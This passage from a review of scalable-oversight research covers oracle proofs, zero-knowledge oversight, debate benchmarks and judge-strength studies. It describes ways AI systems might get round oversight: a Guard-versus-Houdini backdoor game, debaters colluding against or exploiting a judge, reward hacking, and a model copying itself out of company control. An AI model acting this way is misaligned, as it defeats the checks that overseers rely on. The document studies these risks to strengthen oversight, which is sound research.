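| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.83 milliseconds | 0.39 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 |

The verifier used a median of 74 to 80 questions across all sizes, which kept the chance of accepting a false output at about one in a trillion. At the largest size, the computation used about 840,000 times as many questions as the verifier.

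The verifier's computing time was less impressive, because the protocol has a fixed overhead and saved her time only when the computation was larger than about seven million questions. But the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance, so asking a question took almost no time. If each question meant running a large model or paying a person, the verifier would benefit from the protocol at a much smaller size. At the larger sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

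The test shows that the protocol runs and what resources it needs, but it is weak evidence that the protocol is useful. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier who wants to know how a majority voted can poll roughly 80 randomly chosen voters without a prover. The protocol becomes necessary when the computation processes the answers in a more complicated way or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the computations they tested did neither.

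They also chose images for which at least an eighth of the answers had to change, so the test doesn't show how common robustness is. The sets of pixels were random, whereas in the 2018 experiment the debaters chose pixels to persuade the judge. Their analysis did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover. With a real model, the protocol would have to copy the model's state before every question to the prover.

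The verifier also needs to know how robust the computation is before she can decide how many checks to make. The researchers measured robustness by counting all the votes, which a real verifier would not have the resources to do. She would need a reliable estimate from another source, and if it was too high, she would make too few checks.

### When the evidence is confidential

Sometimes the verifier isn't supposed to see the evidence behind an answer. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) give the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that she is fit to work at heights. Her employer wants to know that a physician's judgment supports the conclusion, and she wants to keep her records private. In another example, a company claims that its secret molecule has passed certain laboratory tests, and a possible partner wants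 to check the claim before investing.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers have used such proofs for ordinary computations since the 1980s. In October 2026, Alessandro Chiesa and Burcu Yıldız of EPFL in Lausanne and Ziyi Guan of MIT published a proof that they are impossible for some computations that consult an oracle. The result holds even if the verifier may take longer than the computation itself, a delay an employer might accept in return for privacy.

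The molecule example shows why. Suppose the company has no molecule that passes the tests, so it picks one at random, pretends that it passed, and otherwise follows the honest procedure. The partner can expose the lie only by having the laboratory test that molecule, and she can't order the test without knowing its structure. A dishonest company can therefore fool her unless the procedure lets her learn the structure, in which case she can also learn it from an honest company.

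The theorem also rules out a weaker kind of privacy, in which the partner may learn something about the molecule but can't recover its structure or find another molecule that would pass. But the theorem is about the general case, and some particular computations may still have private proofs. The proof uses a random oracle, which treats the test results as unrelated coin tosses, while similar molecules often behave similarly in a real laboratory.

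Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest debater knows it, Chiesa and colleagues show that no general debate protocol can keep both the opponent and the verifier from recovering it, even when everyone follows the rules. Spot checks are also a problem, because a question about a molecule reveals the molecule to whoever asks it.

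### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues avoid the problem by having the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the drug example, the laboratory would sign a statement that a given molecule passed a given test. The company could then prove, without revealing the molecule, that it holds signed results supporting its claim. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation that needs no oracle, so standard zero-knowledge methods apply.

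If the oracle signs its answers, a single prover can give a short and private proof for any oracle computation. The proof needs only one common cryptographic assumption, that for certain functions it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. The computation doesn't have to be robust, and the prover doesn't need an honest opponent. A contract with one bad clause would no longer be a problem, because the prover couldn't get the lawyer to sign a statement that the clause was fine.

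The verifier has to trust the signer instead, both to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. The signer also sees the confidential questions. For a database or a model, specialised hardware could do the signing.

Signatures work better when the oracle is a laboratory than when it is a person. A laboratory has to run the tests anyway, and signing the results adds little work. A person must answer and sign every question in the computation, because a model can predict her answer but can't forge her signature. The employer can then check the result quickly, but the physician does as much work as before. Scalable oversight is mainly meant to save that human work, so signatures help most where one set of signed answers can support many different conclusions.

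### Training models to prove their answers

In the digit test, the prover was an ordinary program. Using a neural network as the prover would require training it, and two earlier university projects had worked on that problem.

In *Learning to give checkable answers with prover-verifier games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Toronto trained two networks together. The verifier was trained to choose the right answer to a yes-or-no question, while a more powerful prover was trained to make it choose one particular answer, whether or not that answer was right. On two small algorithmic tasks, the verifier learned to use the prover's messages without being misled. It still did well when the researchers stopped training it and searched for messages that would fool it. Unlike the proofs from cryptography, this approach has the networks learn what counts as good evidence.

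Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues instead started with a fixed verifier in *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024). Shafi Goldwasser, of the University of California, Berkeley, helped invent interactive proofs and zero knowledge in the 1980s, and UK AISI lists her among the Alignment Project's advisers. The group trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer correct. For 30 and 42, the model might answer 6 and add that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers. The equation shows that any number dividing both must also divide 6, so no number larger than 6 divides both.

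The verifier in this method almost never accepts a wrong answer, however badly the model has learned. Training only affects how often the model can prove its right answers. But *How to Avoid Debate* points out that the method trains models on problems for which mathematicians already have an interactive proof. These include finding greatest common divisors, but not giving a physician's opinion of a medical record.

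## University and independent tests of debate, 2025–2026

Mathematicians can prove that a verifier for greatest common divisors will almost never accept a wrong answer. Most questions have no such verifier, so researchers test oversight protocols on questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue for a different measure. The three were at the University of Warwick, MATS and ZemblaAI. SPAR brought them together, and Anthropic funded the project. They presented the paper at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than main conference papers.

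### What a model gains by telling the truth

Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, which is open consultancy with a judge who always believes the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would score above 90% without providing any oversight.

They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. Researchers run the protocol twice on the same question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let *t* be the probability the judge gives the true answer after the first run, and *f* the probability she gives the false answer after the second. The agent score difference is

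ASD = log *t* − log *f*.

If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, *t* and *f* are both 1, so the ASD is zero and there is no incentive for the model to be honest.

The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. They do add up to 1 when identical debaters speak at the same time, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the researchers are scoring. In such debates, the ASD is another way of expressing how right the judge was. The new measure mainly changes the comparison with consultancy, because researchers no longer have to assume how often a consultant will lie.

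Sudhir and colleagues tested it on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by Claude. Three models argued in turn, two of them both with and without a calculator. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had no calculator. The results use squared errors instead of logarithms, which makes the ASD equal to 2(*t* − *f*). A perfect score is then 2, and a negative score means the protocol rewards lying.

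| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

In consultancy, the judge believed honest consultants only 14 to 18 percentage points more than dishonest ones. The gap was 61 points when the judge read one argument without asking questions, so the conversation itself seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. Many earlier studies measured debate against consultancy, which here did much worse than a single argument without questions.

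Debate did only slightly better than the judge alone. The scores imply that the judge gave the true answer an average probability of 81% alone and about 85% after a debate. Longer debates did no better than short ones, though Sudhir and colleagues suggest the problems were too simple for extra turns to matter.

They also estimate how a model would respond to these incentives. In their formula, it argues for the truth with probability

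1 / (1 + e^(−ASD/*β*)),

where a smaller *β* means that the model responds more strongly to reward. With *β* set to 1, as in their results, the model would be honest about 80% of the time under debate and 58% under consultancy. Nobody knows the right *β* for a real model in training.

In every result of this kind, researchers told a model to lie and assumed that it would lie about as well as a model with its own reasons to lie. The ASD is also an average, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, because one piece of vulnerable code could be enough for a model to copy itself out of a company's control.

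### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Benchmarks can only test existing models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT tried to predict what happens as the capability gap between overseer and system widens. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Each player has an Elo rating specific to that game, and the difference between the ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning, as in Khan's debate tournament.

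Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general capability, which also has an Elo scale. They fit a line with three parts for the Guard and another for the Houdini. Each line is flat at low general capability, where the model is hopeless at the game, then rises at a constant rate, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game. If the Guard's line rises more steeply, the Guard gains more than the Houdini from the same increase in general capability.

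They checked the idea on a version of Nim, a simple game of taking objects from piles, and then applied it to four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and a wargame. In debate, the debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard. The debate test used questions about common misconceptions and a set-up modelled on Google DeepMind's 2024 study. The debaters' rating stayed flat as the debaters became more capable, while the judge's rating rose with the judge's capability.

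Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that very persuasive debaters need not overwhelm a good judge. But a more capable judge can also answer more of the questions before the debate starts, so its improvement is weak evidence that debate helps. The model also assumes that the debaters oppose each other. Two copies of one system might cooperate against the judge, a problem the study does not address.

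They then considered oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and if that model passes, it oversees a stronger one still. Suppose the overseer has an advantage worth 400 points in some game. Against a system 400 points more capable, it wins half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four stages of 100 points each, all four succeed only 52% of the time, because there are more chances to fail. Adding stages therefore helps only up to a certain number, which depends on the game.

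"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that, for a system 400 Elo points more capable than the first overseer, oversight in stages succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the wargame. The rates are lower for stronger systems. The debate estimate comes from extrapolating a line fitted to results on quiz questions.

### People judging what they don't know

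Two peer-reviewed studies at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have since tested debates between AI models on human judges without hiding a text from the judges. The earlier one, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancy. Fewer people abandoned a correct belief after debate than after consultancy, which tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong.

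For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues, many of them at the University of Buenos Aires, chose subjects that most people know little about. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners, but someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will probably believe that the policy encouraged exploratory research into them.

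Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. Each judge read a single session, so one debate could not affect how they judged the next. About half of the judges started with the wrong general belief.

After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only somewhat above the 50% expected from guessing.

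Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered, to test whether they had learned about the subject or only learned who won. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but the p-value was 1.0, so the experiment provides no good evidence for that claim.

They then tried groups of judges. A weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. Discussion was riskier because, in groups of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even though the judges who were right had been more confident. In mixed groups, the pattern reversed.

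### When a weaker model is the judge

Companies would like to use models as judges because human judges are slower and more expensive. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with model judges and got mixed results. When they gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help.

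Palaestra Research, an independent group, has tried to find out which model judges benefit from debate. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a forum post rewritten in June, reports tests on programming, logic and mathematics. Nothing is hidden from the judge, and software or an answer key can settle who is right. Coefficient Giving supported the work, and the company Thinking Machines gave free use of models.

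A session goes as follows:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A copy of it, the critic, studies the solution and decides whether to agree.
3. In the full version, the two exchange rebuttals.
4. A weaker model from the same family decides whether the solution is correct.

The main baseline is open consultancy, with the proposer as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues also ran debate and consultancy without the later speeches, so the judge saw only the solution and one critique in debate, and only the solution in consultancy.

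Their measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. In their example, a judge that accepts every solution from a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it never catches a mistake.

| Task | Strong model and judge | Full debate | One critique | Open consultancy | Solution only |
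|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
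| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate significantly beat open consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic rows, the first two mathematics rows and the first code row. Nearly all of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, for example because the critic found a test case that a program failed. The judges did not reject more of the correct solutions.

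One of the five successes depends on the baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after open consultancy, but 0.750 with the solution alone. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's extra speeches lowered the judge's score, while debate left it almost unchanged. In the other four, debate also beat the solution alone.

### The threshold for a useful judge

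In the preprint *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge must be above a capability threshold, which varies by subject. By their account, the gpt-oss judge was above it on mathematics but below it on code. They give two conditions instead of a numerical threshold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Judges that were too weak mostly summarised the arguments, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test for both conditions before relying on debate.

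The evidence that successful judges check solutions for themselves is mixed. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make their mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues say the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to work through each solution independently. Because such a judge defers to its critic, it gains from a good one but would also be misled by a bad one.

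The successful judges were also not much weaker than the models they judged. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is one version older than Opus 4.6. The weakest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gained nothing, although it is closer to the position of a person overseeing a superhuman system.

A commenter pointed out that the judge and critic always came from the same model family. Because of this, the judge may understand the critic's arguments unusually well, or both may miss the same mistakes. Elasky and colleagues thought the second possibility was more likely and said they would test pairs from different families.

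### Is it still debate?

Another commenter, addressed as Julian, objected that the critic could agree with the proposer. He wrote that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help. He argued that scalable oversight research needs to test what happens when a capable model tries to win with a false answer, and that a set-up in which the critic may agree does not test this.

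In their reply, Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is not adversarial. They had wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, where the model also chooses its own position, and Zachary Kenton, who led Google DeepMind's 2024 study, had suggested letting the critic choose as well. They hope to train models on both kinds of debate. In their version, one side would gain and the other lose when the two sides disagreed. If they agreed, both would get nothing for a right answer and lose for a wrong one.

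The objection is a good one, and the reply only partly answers it. The penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer would stop the two models from colluding only if someone knows the answer is wrong. The Palaestra experiments can use an answer key to check, but on a hundred-page policy report the judge would have to notice the error without any critic pointing it out.

Julian also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because a judge who guesses at random gets a better score by saying yes half the time than by nearly always saying yes. Elasky and colleagues answered this objection more convincingly. They calculated that, for the larger Qwen pairing on code, guessing at the observed rates would give debate an advantage of about one point, but the actual gap was 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is zero for any judge who guesses, and all five gains remained significant.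 In plain accuracy, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

### Finding questions with known flaws

Questions suitable for testing debate remain scarce. Elasky and colleagues had to abandon several test sets because the official answers were often wrong, and others because the models already answered nearly every question correctly.

Modulo Research, which ran the confirmation bias study, built *FindTheFlaws* (2025) for this purpose. It contains five sets of questions on medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Each question comes with long worked solutions, and experts have either confirmed the reasoning or marked where it goes wrong. Researchers can use these annotations to check whether a critic found the real error. The judge's verdict alone doesn't show this, because a judge may reject a wrong solution for a mistake that isn't there.

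When Modulo asked people to locate errors in science and mathematics solutions, the exact location was often ambiguous, even to people who had both the correct and the flawed answer. Modulo also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide whether a model had found the same error as the experts, which could introduce further mistakes. Nobody wrote the flaws to get past a particular overseer, as a deceptive model might.

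By 2025 the best models matched or exceeded Modulo's cautious estimates of expert performance on most of the five sets. The collection is still useful for experiments with weaker judges. Modulo's founder also worked on a study of debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

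### Training the judge on pictures

In an August 2026 post on an online forum, researchers described a more careful version of the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. They divided each picture of a digit, a piece of clothing or an everyday object into 36 squares and let the judge, a small image classifier, see four of them. A program chose which squares to reveal by calculating the best play against the judge, so a bad result could not be due to weak debaters.

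Unlike the 2018 experiment, this one included consultancy, in which a single agent names what is in the picture and picks all four squares. The researchers measured how often the agent named the right thing, since a user would receive that answer.

The first judge was trained only on random squares. As the consultant became better at choosing squares, the judge's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the pictures, because the consultant had learned to find unusual combinations that fooled the judge. With debate, accuracy held steady and ended 5 to 23 points higher than with consultancy. However, it was never more than 3 points higher than the accuracy from averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible set of four squares, which needs no debater.

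Then they trained the judge on the squares the agents actually chose, and gave it the agent's claim. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. On digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best version of debate reached 94.1%. The trained judge had learned to accept the agent's claim most of the time, while rejecting enough false claims to discourage them.

The researchers concluded that debate had mainly prevented an agent from exploiting an untrained judge. A judge who had seen the agent's tricks no longer needed an opponent to block them. This is a serious challenge to experiments that use untrained judges, including most of those on language models. But four squares gave the debaters little to argue about, and they could not explain anything. Language gives a judge access to reasoning she could not do herself, which is the help debate is supposed to provide.

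### Why the results disagree

| Test | Judge | Baseline | Result for debate | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudhir and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Judge alone, consultancy | Slightly better than alone, far better than consultancy | Workshop |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Assigned consultancy | 70.1%, against 60.0% | Peer reviewed |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Answers before the session, assigned consultancy | Up 16 points; consultancy no gain | Peer reviewed |
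| Carro and colleagues | Weaker models | Answers before the session | Mixed | Peer reviewed |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker models | Open consultancy | Better in five of eight comparisons | Preprint and forum post |
| Picture experiment | Untrained classifier | Consultancy | 5 to 23 points better | Forum post |
| Picture experiment | Trained classifier | Consultancy | No meaningful gain | Forum post |

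Some of the disagreement comes from differences in judge strength. Debate helps less when the judge is too weak to follow the arguments or too strong to learn much from them. Palaestra's results fit this pattern, as do those of Kenton and colleagues. In their 2024 study, the weakest and strongest judges both did worse with debate when no information was hidden from them. Judge strength doesn't explain everything, though. In the Buenos Aires study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same accuracy, but one became more accurate with debate and the other less.

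The judge also needs some way to check what the debaters say, but a little checking can make its decisions worse. In a small experiment described on a forum in 2026, language models debated questions about invented countries, and the judge could ask another model, which had read descriptions of the countries, a few yes-or-no questions about the facts. A small judge model picked the dishonest debater 18.6% of the time with no questions and 26.1% of the time with two. The judge often asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater because the claim was correct.

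Training also matters, but most of these tests only instructed models to argue, without training them to win. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training debaters to win made the judge more accurate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and others in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Training may also make rebuttals more helpful, although they have seemed useless in a series of experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained models with an AI judge that they deliberately weakened by preventing it from reasoning at length. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable when a critic answered the first speaker, and more reliable still when the first speaker could reply. The extra reply made no difference with a stronger judge. Palaestra's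 judges may have been too capable for rebuttals to help, or its debaters too inexperienced to write useful ones.

Debate looks best when compared with consultancy in which the answer is assigned, and the two studies with human judges tested only that form, not open consultancy. In the Buenos Aires study, Claude Opus 4.5 could very probably have answered correctly that supersonic airliners had existed, and a person who asked it directly and believed the reply might well have done better than the 57.6% that judges reached after watching two copies of it argue.
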